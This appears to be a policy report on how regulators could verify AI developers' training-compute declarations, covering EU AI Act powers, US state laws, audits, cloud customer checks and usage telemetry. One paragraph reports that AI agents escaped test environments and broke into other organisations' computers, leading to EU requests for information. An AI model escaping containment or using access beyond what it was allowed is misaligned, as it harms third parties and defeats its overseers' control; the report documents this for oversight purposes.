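- the model's known or estimated energy consumption;
- the architecture and number of parameters;
- information on the training data, including the number of data points.

An official can make a first check using only this file, by putting the parameters and the quantity of data into the model-based formula and comparing the result with the declared compute. The energy entry is a useful further check only if the developer metered its consumption. The Act allows a developer that doesn't know its energy consumption to estimate it from the computing resources used, and such an estimate will be consistent with the declared compute even if the declared compute is wrong.

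There is also a gap for open-source models. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. If such a developer wrongly decides that its model is below 10²⁵ FLOP, it won't notify the Commission and will believe it doesn't have to keep a record of the compute.

### How the Commission can check a declaration

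The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can ask for documents under Article 91 of the Act, evaluate a model under Article 92, demand changes and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office normally reviews documents before it evaluates a model. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, it may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the office. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

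Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can require access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, up to the level of access that the developer's own staff have. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can appoint outside experts, but must first consider any ownership, staff or resources an expert shares with a developer, and any contracts between them, over at least the previous 12 months.

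These powers are better suited to finding out what a model can do than how much compute was used to train it. For example, the developer of the illustrative model in the previous section, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, could claim to have used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and not notify the Commission. An evaluator with the weights could check the parameter count. But the developer could make the formula produce the lower total by claiming to have trained on 3.75 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and the weights don't record the number of tokens. The hosting infrastructure may not help either, because the model may run on different machines from those that trained it.

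To show that the claim is false, the Commission would need the training logs, dataset records or chip invoices. It can ask the developer for all of these, and forging a consistent set would be much harder than changing one number. Article 91 gives the Commission this power over developers, but no direct way to demand the same invoices from an unrelated compute provider.

The Commission would also need a reason to investigate. If it learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has reported, it can classify the model itself. The scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, can alert it to such a model. The AI Office has also opened complaint and whistleblower tools. A model that scores far better than others with the same declared compute would be an obvious candidate for an alert, though its developer may have reported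 honestly and used a better training method.

Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The Commission can fine a developer for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, for refusing access to a model, or for breaking the underlying duty. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. An honest estimate within the Commission's 30% margin of error shouldn't lead to a fine, even if the true figure is above the threshold.

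Amendments to the Act in July 2026 also gave the Commission a power of inspection, but over AI systems rather than the models themselves. It covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A draft regulation of October 2026 would give the Commission five years to impose a fine in these cases. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Inspectors might come across records of how a chatbot's developer trained the underlying model, but their purpose would be to check the chatbot.

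### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

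One set of requests went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered security against theft, access for outside evaluators, and how developers monitor use of a model after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, adds that those with systemic-risk models also received questions about their additional duties. Training compute is not among the subjects described in these three accounts.

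Accounts differ on how binding the requests were. Mondaq describes them as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply. For models, Euractiv reports that if a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the developer risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one. A developer that wants to hide something may therefore face less risk at first by delaying its answer than by giving a false one.

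The next requests followed incidents during the summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission contacted both companies in October. In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

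The Commission has so far focused on safety practices, where it had incidents to investigate, but an understated compute figure causes no visible incident. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) summarises an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use and test results.

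### State laws in the US

With no federal reporting rule, American states have passed their own. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law places heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

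These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days. They don't have to report how much compute they use, because SB 53 uses compute only to determine who is covered. The law gives the office no power to examine training logs or the model.

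The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it and whether the developer follows its framework. A false claim to have used 9 × 10²⁵ operations doesn't clearly fall under any of these. The developer would break the law mainly by failing to publish the documents that a covered company must publish. To prove that, the Attorney General would have to show that the developer had crossed the threshold, without a filed figure to start from. This may not matter much for a well-known developer, which would find it hard to deny having trained a very large model. The problem is more serious for a wealthy company that has only just begun to train models on this scale.

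New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two tests of compute and revenue. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services supervises them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have to register from November 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, 2026).

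Registration gives New York a list of covered developers and their owners, which California lacks. The ownership details help officials apply the revenue test, because a small subsidiary may train the model while most of the revenue belongs to its parent company. They also make it easier to match a developer with the names on a compute provider's accounts. Officials still can't tell from these details how much compute a developer used, and a company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold won't register.

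| Regime | Role of the compute figure | Who can check it, and how | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule, 2024 (never in force) | Decides who reports; total computing power required for clusters | BIS, by written questions and, if necessary, inspection of records and premises | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison for wilful non-compliance |
| EU AI Act | Filed for models above 10²⁵ FLOP; kept on file for most others | AI Office, by document requests and access to the model | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
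| California, SB 53 | Decides who is covered | Attorney General, with no special access to training records | Up to $1 million per violation, for false statements about catastrophic risk or a failure to publish |
| New York, RAISE Act | Decides who is covered | New office that supervises developers, starting from the register | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, per violation |

### Independent audits

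Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits, which the laws of California and New York do not. An auditor can work inside the company, question its staff and compare its declarations with its files. For a government agency with few technical staff, this may be the only realistic way to have the training records read.

An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its published safety procedures does not need to recalculate the compute, so the audit could miss a false figure. To test the figure, the auditor would have to establish which runs contributed to the model, count the tokens from the logs, and compare the result with the chip-hours on the compute provider's invoices. Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters, because a firm that depends on a developer for future work has a reason to avoid a damaging finding. For this reason, the Commission has to look at recent contracts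 before it appoints an expert.

The federal government has also asked for outside auditors, but through a voluntary accord rather than a law. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that gave its auditor a false figure would break a promise but would not, by that act alone, violate a reporting law.

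Even a careful, independent auditor starts with the runs the developer has declared. If the developer trained another model on rented chips and kept the logs elsewhere, the files for the declared model could still be completely accurate. To find the undeclared run, the auditor would have to look for payments that match no declared run, or ask all the compute providers the developer might have used whether they had supplied it.

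## Customer identity records at cloud providers

When an auditor or official asks a compute provider about an undeclared training run, the provider can search its records only for names it has. It knows who opened each account and who pays the bills, but it may not know who the beneficial owner is or which organisation will use the finished model.

### What a provider learns from a sale

Cloud companies have no common standard for identifying customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), companies and other respondents to a 2021 US government consultation said that providers normally ask for an email address and a means of payment, but that practices otherwise vary.

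Large orders get more attention from providers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that a customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to request them in advance and negotiate a contract worth tens of millions of dollars with a sales team. They suspect that providers already investigate such customers to make sure they will pay. But a large deposit may convince a provider that a customer will pay without revealing who owns the customer.

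Suppose a holding company sets up one subsidiary to rent chips and another to sell access to the model trained on them. The invoices name the first subsidiary, the second uses the model, and the beneficial owner is whoever controls the holding company. The provider could find the owner by asking for documents and checking company registers. It would have more trouble finding the user, because the customer may not decide who will use the model until after the rental ends.

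A customer's order gives some indication of what the customer plans to do. Egan and Heim note that orders generally specify the type of cluster, how the chips are networked and the number of chip-hours, which tend to differ between training and other work. They suggest that providers start with these details when checking a customer's stated purpose, since doing so doesn't require looking at code or data.

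### Egan and Heim's proposal

Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where the law requires firms to verify who their clients are. When Egan and Heim proposed similar checks for compute providers, American providers didn't have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. US export controls restricted sales of these chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent them remotely. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals, partly because it could push customers towards foreign providers. They also argued that remote access is easier to control than exports, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but a seller can't take back an exported chip.

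Their scheme starts with a compute threshold, which they suggested setting at about the amount used for models such as GPT-4. Only a handful of models would have crossed it at the time, and the government would review it regularly. Providers would convert the chip-hours they bill into operations and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before a customer reached 100%, the provider would have to complete the identity checks or end the customer's access.

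Egan and Heim call this conversion from chip-hours to operations easy, but it requires an assumption about utilisation. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a customer using H100 chips at 40% utilisation would need about 70 million chip-hours to cross it. A provider that assumed the chips always ran at their 16-bit peak speed would count the customer as over the threshold after 28 million. Egan and Heim also note that a developer's total compute may be two to four times what it uses for training, so a provider that counted all of it as training would overestimate further. Both errors lead a provider to check identities too early, which does little harm.

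A provider would identify the customer company, its managers and its beneficial owners, and check their answers against government registers at home and abroad. It would ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, investigate anyone the customer sublet it to. After the sale, providers would keep checking for fraud by looking for one customer behind several accounts, orders that outgrew the stated project, and patterns of use that didn't match the stated purpose. They would also keep records of the large orders they accepted or refused. Records of refusals could help investigators, because a rejected customer may try another provider.

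Providers would report only customers that matched a high-risk profile defined by the government. Signs of high risk would include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions;
- strong links to a country of concern;
- an unclear source of funds;
- a request for much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

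Most large customers would match none of these, so their records would stay with the provider. The scheme would therefore help the government find out who was behind a run it already suspected, but it wouldn't produce a list of all large runs.

Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme, with help from the department's export-control officials and from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering. The unit would be able to impose substantial fines and order a provider to stop serving a customer. They also suggested spot checks on customers and rewards for employees who report violations.

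### The 2024 proposed rule for cloud providers

In January 2024, several months before it proposed quarterly reports from developers, BIS proposed a separate rule for cloud providers. The rule would implement two presidential orders. In January 2021, President Trump ordered identity checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers' training runs.

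The identity checks had no compute threshold and covered nearly every kind of rented computing infrastructure, including free trials. A provider would have had to find out whether each customer and all its beneficial owners were American, then verify the identities of only the foreign ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or who owns or controls at least 25% of it.

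| Information | Egan and Heim | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, tax number or equivalent | All business names, main place of business, country of incorporation, where it will use the service |
| Managers | Directors, senior managers and board members | Anyone with substantial control, as a beneficial owner |
| Beneficial owners | Name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address, government identity number | Name, address, email address and telephone number |
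| Payment | Source of funds, if unclear | Means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet |
| Internet addresses | A sign of risk if they are in a country of concern | Recorded with the date and time of each access |
| Purpose | Brief description | Only for a training run the provider must report |

Providers could have chosen their own verification methods, as long as these gave them a reasonable belief that they knew who the customer was. They would have kept the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, and told BIS each year how many foreign customers they had failed to verify. This number would have been a useful measure of data quality, although it would not have included false identities that providers accepted as genuine.

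A provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction that could allow a foreign customer to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions for such a model separately, and these might have included an amount of compute. The report would have included the names of the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the arrangements for protecting the model's weights. BIS did not request an estimate of operations in its later proposal for American developers.

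The duty to report depended on the provider's "knowledge" of the transaction. Under the definition in US export law, this includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignores or avoids the facts. In one of the proposal's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits. If the American company has reason to believe that the foreign one will use the credits to train a covered model, it must report the transaction.

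BIS wanted each provider to describe the tools and procedures it used to detect training runs, but didn't require providers to scan customers' work for them. A provider with no such tools or procedures would have had to say so in writing. Even so, the system would have worked best when customers openly discussed their plans. A provider that knew only that a customer had rented a large cluster might reasonably have been unsure whether it had anything to report.

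BIS hadn't completed this rule either when Trump revoked Biden's order and with it the instruction to require training reports. The identity checks also rest on Trump's own 2021 order, but it is unclear whether the department still plans to introduce them. BIS has since addressed part of the problem with a November 2026 export rule that makes suppliers ask whether foreign data centres serve customers from China and other restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

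### Costs and objections

The main objections date from the 2021 consultation, before the government added AI training to the plan. The consultation drew 21 comments on identity checks, and most commenters who discussed cost expected it to be substantial. In its 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the cost to American companies at $270,672 to $171.7 million a year.

This range is wide mainly because BIS didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate assumes 25 affected providers, 20 of which would need to set up new checks. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most of them didn't sell cloud services. The average cost per company that would need new checks is roughly $13,500 in the low estimate and $93,500 in the high one.

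Some of BIS's assumptions look optimistic. It assumed that identifying and verifying each new customer would take 20 minutes, and that no company would have more than 1,000 such customers a year. Twenty minutes may be enough to check one person's documents, but not to trace a company's owners through several countries. BIS also assumed that reporting a training run would take 20 minutes, even though the report had to cover any theft of model weights or similar incident in the previous four years. Its estimate of the government's costs contains an arithmetical error. BIS put the cost of reviewing 500 notifications at $409,200, but its stated hours and pay rate come to $1,023,000.

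To address the concerns about cost, BIS let providers adapt their checks to their size and risks, and let American resellers adopt their supplier's procedures. Providers with a good programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from reporting training runs. Some commenters had opposed any exemptions, arguing that these would weaken the rule.

Egan and Heim answer the cost objection differently, by proposing to check only the few customers who buy enormous amounts of compute. The providers that can serve such customers are mostly large companies with staff to do the work, and one of them, Microsoft, had called for know-your-customer checks. This is a good argument for their scheme, but it is little help in estimating what the much broader 2024 rule would have cost a small reseller.

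Commenters also worried about losing foreign business. The 2021 order allowed the government to restrict or ban accounts held by particular foreigners or by customers in particular countries, and some warned that foreign customers would respond by moving to providers outside the United States. BIS proposed to consider the effect on American companies' competitiveness before imposing such a restriction. Egan and Heim see a similar danger and want other countries to adopt the same checks, but adoption would take years, and customers could move in the meantime.

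Some commenters asked BIS to respect European and Californian data-protection law. Others worried instead that European law had already made it harder for American police to obtain records from companies that register internet domain names. BIS replied that the law either didn't protect the information it wanted or allowed an exception. This reply is too general to show which exception would cover, for example, a log of every internet address a European customer had used to access its account. The proposal did require providers to restrict the records to employees who needed them and to protect them by encryption or other means.

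Other commenters doubted that the checks would work, because skilled hackers would get around them. Supporters wanted record-keeping to apply widely so that it would cover a large share of malicious activity. Both could be right, since the checks could identify many careless offenders but miss the most capable ones. But a regulator looking for a hidden training run is mainly interested in organisations with a lot of money and expert advice.

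### How reliable the identities would be

A cloud provider learns who owns a customer mainly from the customer. It can check the answers against a company register, but companies often supply the information in registers themselves, so a match may show only that the company gave the same answer twice.

Egan and Heim hoped that a US ownership register, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful for hiding an owner. The register was to require companies registered in the United States to tell FinCEN who controls them. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so the register no longer helps to identify a foreign owner behind a domestic company.

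A shareholder with less than 25% counts as a beneficial owner only if they have substantial control, which is harder to establish from documents than a shareholding. Ownership can also change after the check, and the sale of a distant parent company might not change anything visible in the account. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to make customers report new beneficial owners. Providers would also have had to repeat their checks periodically, but each could have decided how often.

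Resellers make the records less reliable because each one is responsible for identifying its own customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that American providers deal only with foreign resellers that had adequate identity checks. A provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship after learning that a reseller hadn't corrected a failure. But the description of procedures that the provider received wouldn't have shown whether the reseller's staff followed them. BIS couldn't estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers treat that information as confidential.

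When a corporate group spreads a training run over several providers, each provider might correctly identify a different subsidiary without anyone adding up the group's compute. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information, possibly through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. The method works best when both lists contain the same unique identifier. Egan and Heim propose collecting identity and tax numbers, but BIS left out national identity numbers because it considered checking them too burdensome. Names and addresses are less reliable for matching because spellings vary and companies move.

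Competition law is another obstacle, because rival companies may not be allowed to exchange information about their customers. US authorities have said that a well-designed system for sharing information about cyber threats would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Lists of large customers and their orders are more commercially sensitive, so Egan and Heim want official guidance or, if necessary, legislation. A government office that received the records directly could match them without showing competitors one another's business, but it would hold data on many customers who had done nothing suspicious.

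### What banking experience suggests

American banks have had reporting duties since the 1970s, but according to Egan and Heim, regulators didn't enforce them from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people split larger sums across accounts or days. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime.

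This history suggests that penalties make companies file reports, but it doesn't show that the reports name the right people. The law also requires banks to identify their customers' beneficial owners, but shell companies still caused FinCEN so much difficulty that it created the ownership register. Egan and Heim don't say how often banks identify the true owner, so the banking evidence can't be used to estimate an error rate for cloud providers. They expect identity checks to be easy for cloud customers because companies already have the documents ready for their banks. A shell company that has satisfied a bank could therefore probably satisfy a cloud provider with the same documents.

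Checking customers should in some ways be easier for large-scale compute than for banking. Very few organisations buy enough compute to train the largest models, so officials could investigate each one individually. Banks have to check enormous numbers of customers, and Egan and Heim put the cost of all work against financial crime in the United States at $40.7 billion in 2022. A large training run is also harder to divide than a sum of money.

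In other respects, banks have international support that cloud providers lack. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets common standards and publicly lists countries with weak safeguards. The Egmont Group connects 166 national financial intelligence units. Officials investigating a cloud customer with owners in several countries have no comparable network for compute records.

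A bank that transfers money normally records the receiving account, so an investigator knows where to look next. A cloud provider has no equivalent record when a customer copies a finished model to its own machines and gives it to another organisation. Even if the provider has correctly identified the customer and its owner, it might not know who now has the model.

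## Usage measurements at cloud providers

Usage measurements can give a compute provider some evidence of whether a customer is training a model, which the customer's identity alone doesn't reveal. These measurements cover how many chips a job occupies and for how long, how much power the chips draw, and how they exchange data. The provider can collect all of them without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues propose using them to infer how much compute a job used and whether it was training or inference.

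### What providers can measure

Providers need some of these measurements for billing and others to keep their machines working. Heim and colleagues gathered their information on what providers store by early 2024, so practice may have changed since.

| Measurement | What it indicates about a job | Does the provider already store it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and how they are networked | The largest job the customer could run | Yes, to set up the machines and bill for them |
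| Hours in use | With the number of chips, an upper limit on compute | Yes, for billing |
| Data entering and leaving the cluster | Whether machines elsewhere take part | Providers meter it and sometimes bill for it |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and in what rhythm | Some providers do |
| Traffic between servers | Which machines are working on the same job | Some providers do |
| Activity of a chip's cores and memory | How busy the chip is, and how steadily | Some providers do |
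| Operations performed, by number format | A direct count of compute | Rarely; most would need to start collecting it |
| Changes to the weights in memory | Training changes them and inference doesn't | No; not possible at present |

Measurements from inside the chip are hardest to get when a customer rents a "bare metal" server, which comes without the provider's management software. The customer then controls everything that runs on the machine, but the provider still controls the network and can measure its traffic.

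The operation count would be the most useful of the measurements that providers rarely store. Chips already contain the necessary counters, but reading them may require a tool from the chip's manufacturer, and providers would have to explain the new collection in their terms of service. Each provider sets its own policy on how long to keep detailed readings, so an official who asks about a run a year later may find the invoices but not the power or traffic data.

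### How much compute a job used

Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate a customer's compute. The simpler one applies the hardware formula to billing data, with an assumed utilisation.

The illustrative run from earlier sections occupied 16,000 H100 chips for 66 days, or about 25 million chip-hours. At the chips' peak 16-bit speed, this would have amounted to at most about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Utilisation was 40%, so the actual total was 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can't work out the actual total from the invoice, because the invoice would have been the same at 20% or 60% utilisation.

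An upper limit can show that a customer stayed below a threshold, but not that it crossed one. In this case, the limit is 9 × 10²⁵ if the customer didn't use 8-bit numbers, which is just under the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. The chips can perform twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which would raise the limit to 1.8 × 10²⁶. A provider that doesn't know the number format has to use the higher limit, so it can't rule out that the customer crossed the threshold.

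The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is far below either limit. If the customer trained a single 16-bit model, it would be below the threshold only if utilisation were under about 11%, which would be extremely low for such an expensive run. But the customer might instead have trained four models below the threshold, using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each.

The other method replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements. A provider can record how busy the chips' cores were, read the operation counters, or estimate the number of operations from the flow of data to and from memory. Power draw is a less direct measure, because it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations and moving data also uses energy. A provider can improve the estimate by calibrating it for a particular chip.

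Even a perfectly measured total is only an upper limit on a model's training compute, because some of the operations may not have contributed to the model, as Heim and colleagues point out. For example, if the illustrative developer recomputed the whole forward pass, the chips would perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. The counters would reach 4.8 × 10²⁵, while the correct figure under the European Commission's rules would still be 3.6 × 10²⁵. An official who compared the two without knowing about the recomputation might wrongly accuse the developer of underreporting.

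### Separating one job from another

To tell one large run from four smaller ones, a provider has to know which chips worked together. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows how to work this out from network traffic. The researchers, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, wanted to find out why customers' training runs were slowing down. Huawei's engineers knew which machines each customer rented, but not how many jobs ran on them.

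The method relies on chips in a training job exchanging data with each other but not with chips in other jobs. Network switches record the source, destination, size and time of each transfer. The software puts two chips in the same group whenever one sends data to the other. Chips inside one server can communicate without going through a switch, so the software then merges any groups that occupy exactly the same servers.

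Jiang and colleagues report that one minute of traffic was enough to identify every training job correctly in their evaluation, which included a cluster of 2,880 chips. They could also tell when each training step ended, because the chips then exchange large amounts of data to update the model. The resulting timelines were accurate to within 0.3%.

With this method, a provider could tell whether the 25 million chip-hours went to one job or four. It could also count the training steps, but to convert them into tokens it would need to know how much text the model processed in each step, which customers don't normally disclose. The method was built for a platform that customers used for training, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether it could distinguish training from inference.

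### Training or inference

In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle for weeks. They calculate, exchange the results, update the weights and start again. Inference is less regular because it depends on when users send requests. Heim and colleagues therefore expect a frontier training run to have several recognisable features:

- tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them;
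- fairly constant use of the chips' cores, where inference is typically variable;
- regular patterns of traffic within and between servers;
- little communication with the internet.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list the few hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It would run or simulate known jobs on each configuration and use the measurements to set limits or to train a classifier, a program that sorts new jobs into categories. Customers who wanted one of these configurations would verify their identity and state what the chips were for. The provider would then compare that statement with the classifier's result and investigate if they disagreed or the classifier was uncertain. They suggest that the provider could inform the government only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

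When they wrote, the best evidence that this would work came from smaller research computers. They cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on data from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the labelled jobs in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) were all AI training jobs, so this result is weak evidence of how well a classifier can separate training from inference.

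Heim and colleagues had other doubts about such experiments. In most cases, the experimenters had run the jobs themselves, probably with more standardised software and data than real customers use, and on only a few hardware configurations. An error rate of 5% may also be too high when a mistake could lead to a report to a regulator. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 were training runs, a classifier that was right 95% of the time for both training and other jobs would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. Most of its alarms would therefore be false. The classifier would also need regular updates, because new algorithms and chips change the patterns it detects.

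### Recent experiments

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether usage measurements can distinguish training from inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard, including power, temperature, memory use and data transfer. They recorded these once a second, which didn't measurably slow the jobs. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half of the training runs were attempts to disguise the training.

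Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on all but one of the undisguised types of work and tested it on the missing one, repeating this for each type. On average, it was 97.6% accurate at judging whether a job was training. When they instead left out one chip model at a time, accuracy was above 99% for every chip model, probably because the training data already included many of the same jobs on other chips.

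In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified workloads using only electrical current, which they measured with a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, all on a single Nvidia H200. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it hadn't seen before. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the weights, because memory speed limits that stage and the chip briefly draws less power.

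Compute providers don't have readings like the ones Gargiulo and Kulp used. Their probe took 10 million samples a second. Accuracy hardly fell when they kept only one sample in 256, but that is still about 39,000 a second. Their result is good evidence that training has a recognisable electrical pattern, but Rahman and Tajdari's result is a better guide to what a provider could do with the data it can easily collect.

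Neither experiment came close to frontier scale. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters. All their runs together took about 117 chip-hours, which the illustrative run would use in less than half a minute. Gargiulo and Kulp's models had no more than 21 billion parameters. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from a whole data centre's power draw, but they used simulated data.

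Larger runs may be easier to recognise, since training on many chips produces traffic patterns that a single chip can't. Rahman and Tajdari also cite a study of Microsoft's cloud that found systematic differences in power use between training and inference. But a commercial provider has far more varied customers and software than a laboratory, which may make recognition harder. A provider could find out whether a classifier works under these conditions by testing it on past jobs whose purpose customers were willing to confirm.

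All these accuracy figures are for customers who aren't trying to hide anything. A customer who disguises training can lower the accuracy, though this usually makes the training less efficient.

### Reinforcement learning

The experiments sorted each job into a single category, but reinforcement learning is training that consists largely of inference. After each update of the weights, the model generates new attempts at its tasks. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, report that this takes from 49% to more than 90% of the time in each round, and that the share is larger when answers are longer. Developers generate the attempts with the same software they use to serve the public.

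A provider's usage measurements depend on how the developer arranges the work. According to *CTRL* (2026), some systems alternate between generation and weight updates on the same chips, while others divide the chips into two groups, one for each task. The CTRL system runs both tasks on the same chips at the same time.

A provider could easily undercount training compute when a developer divides the work among separate groups of chips. Suppose the illustrative developer used its 16,000 chips for reinforcement learning, 12,000 to generate attempts and 4,000 to update the weights. A provider that classified each group separately would count only a quarter of the chip-hours as training. Under the Commission's rules, the compute used to generate attempts appears to count as training compute too.

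A provider could instead overestimate the compute if it assumed 40% utilisation for all 16,000 chips. When a model generates text, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so they perform fewer operations per hour than in pre-training. The upper limit of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 16-bit work would still hold, since it doesn't depend on what the chips were doing.

The provider might recognise the arrangement from network traffic between the two groups, because the one that updates the weights has to keep sending new ones to the other. A public service does not need new weights so often. Internet traffic is a less reliable sign. *ReFlow* (2026) explains that a model learning to act as an agent may use tools or external environments while it generates its attempts, so such a training run could communicate with the outside world much as a public service does.

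Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp lists reinforcement learning among their training jobs, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it. Heim and colleagues cautiously considered detection likely to be feasible for large-scale pre-training and inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for regulation. A provider could rely less on this distinction by reporting the total compute for all the machines that work together and asking the customer how it used them.

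### Jobs divided among providers

A provider can measure only the part of a job that runs on its own servers. Heim and colleagues think it would be relatively easy to notice a run spread over several of one provider's data centres, but much harder to notice one spread over several providers.

If the illustrative developer rented 4,000 chips from each of four providers for the same 66 days, each provider would measure about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. The upper limit calculated from each provider's invoices would be 2.3 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold. A regulator that asked providers for measured totals would have no reason to look further. If it asked for upper limits instead, it would have four customers to investigate and might discover that they were the same company, but it would also have to investigate many customers who had done nothing reportable.

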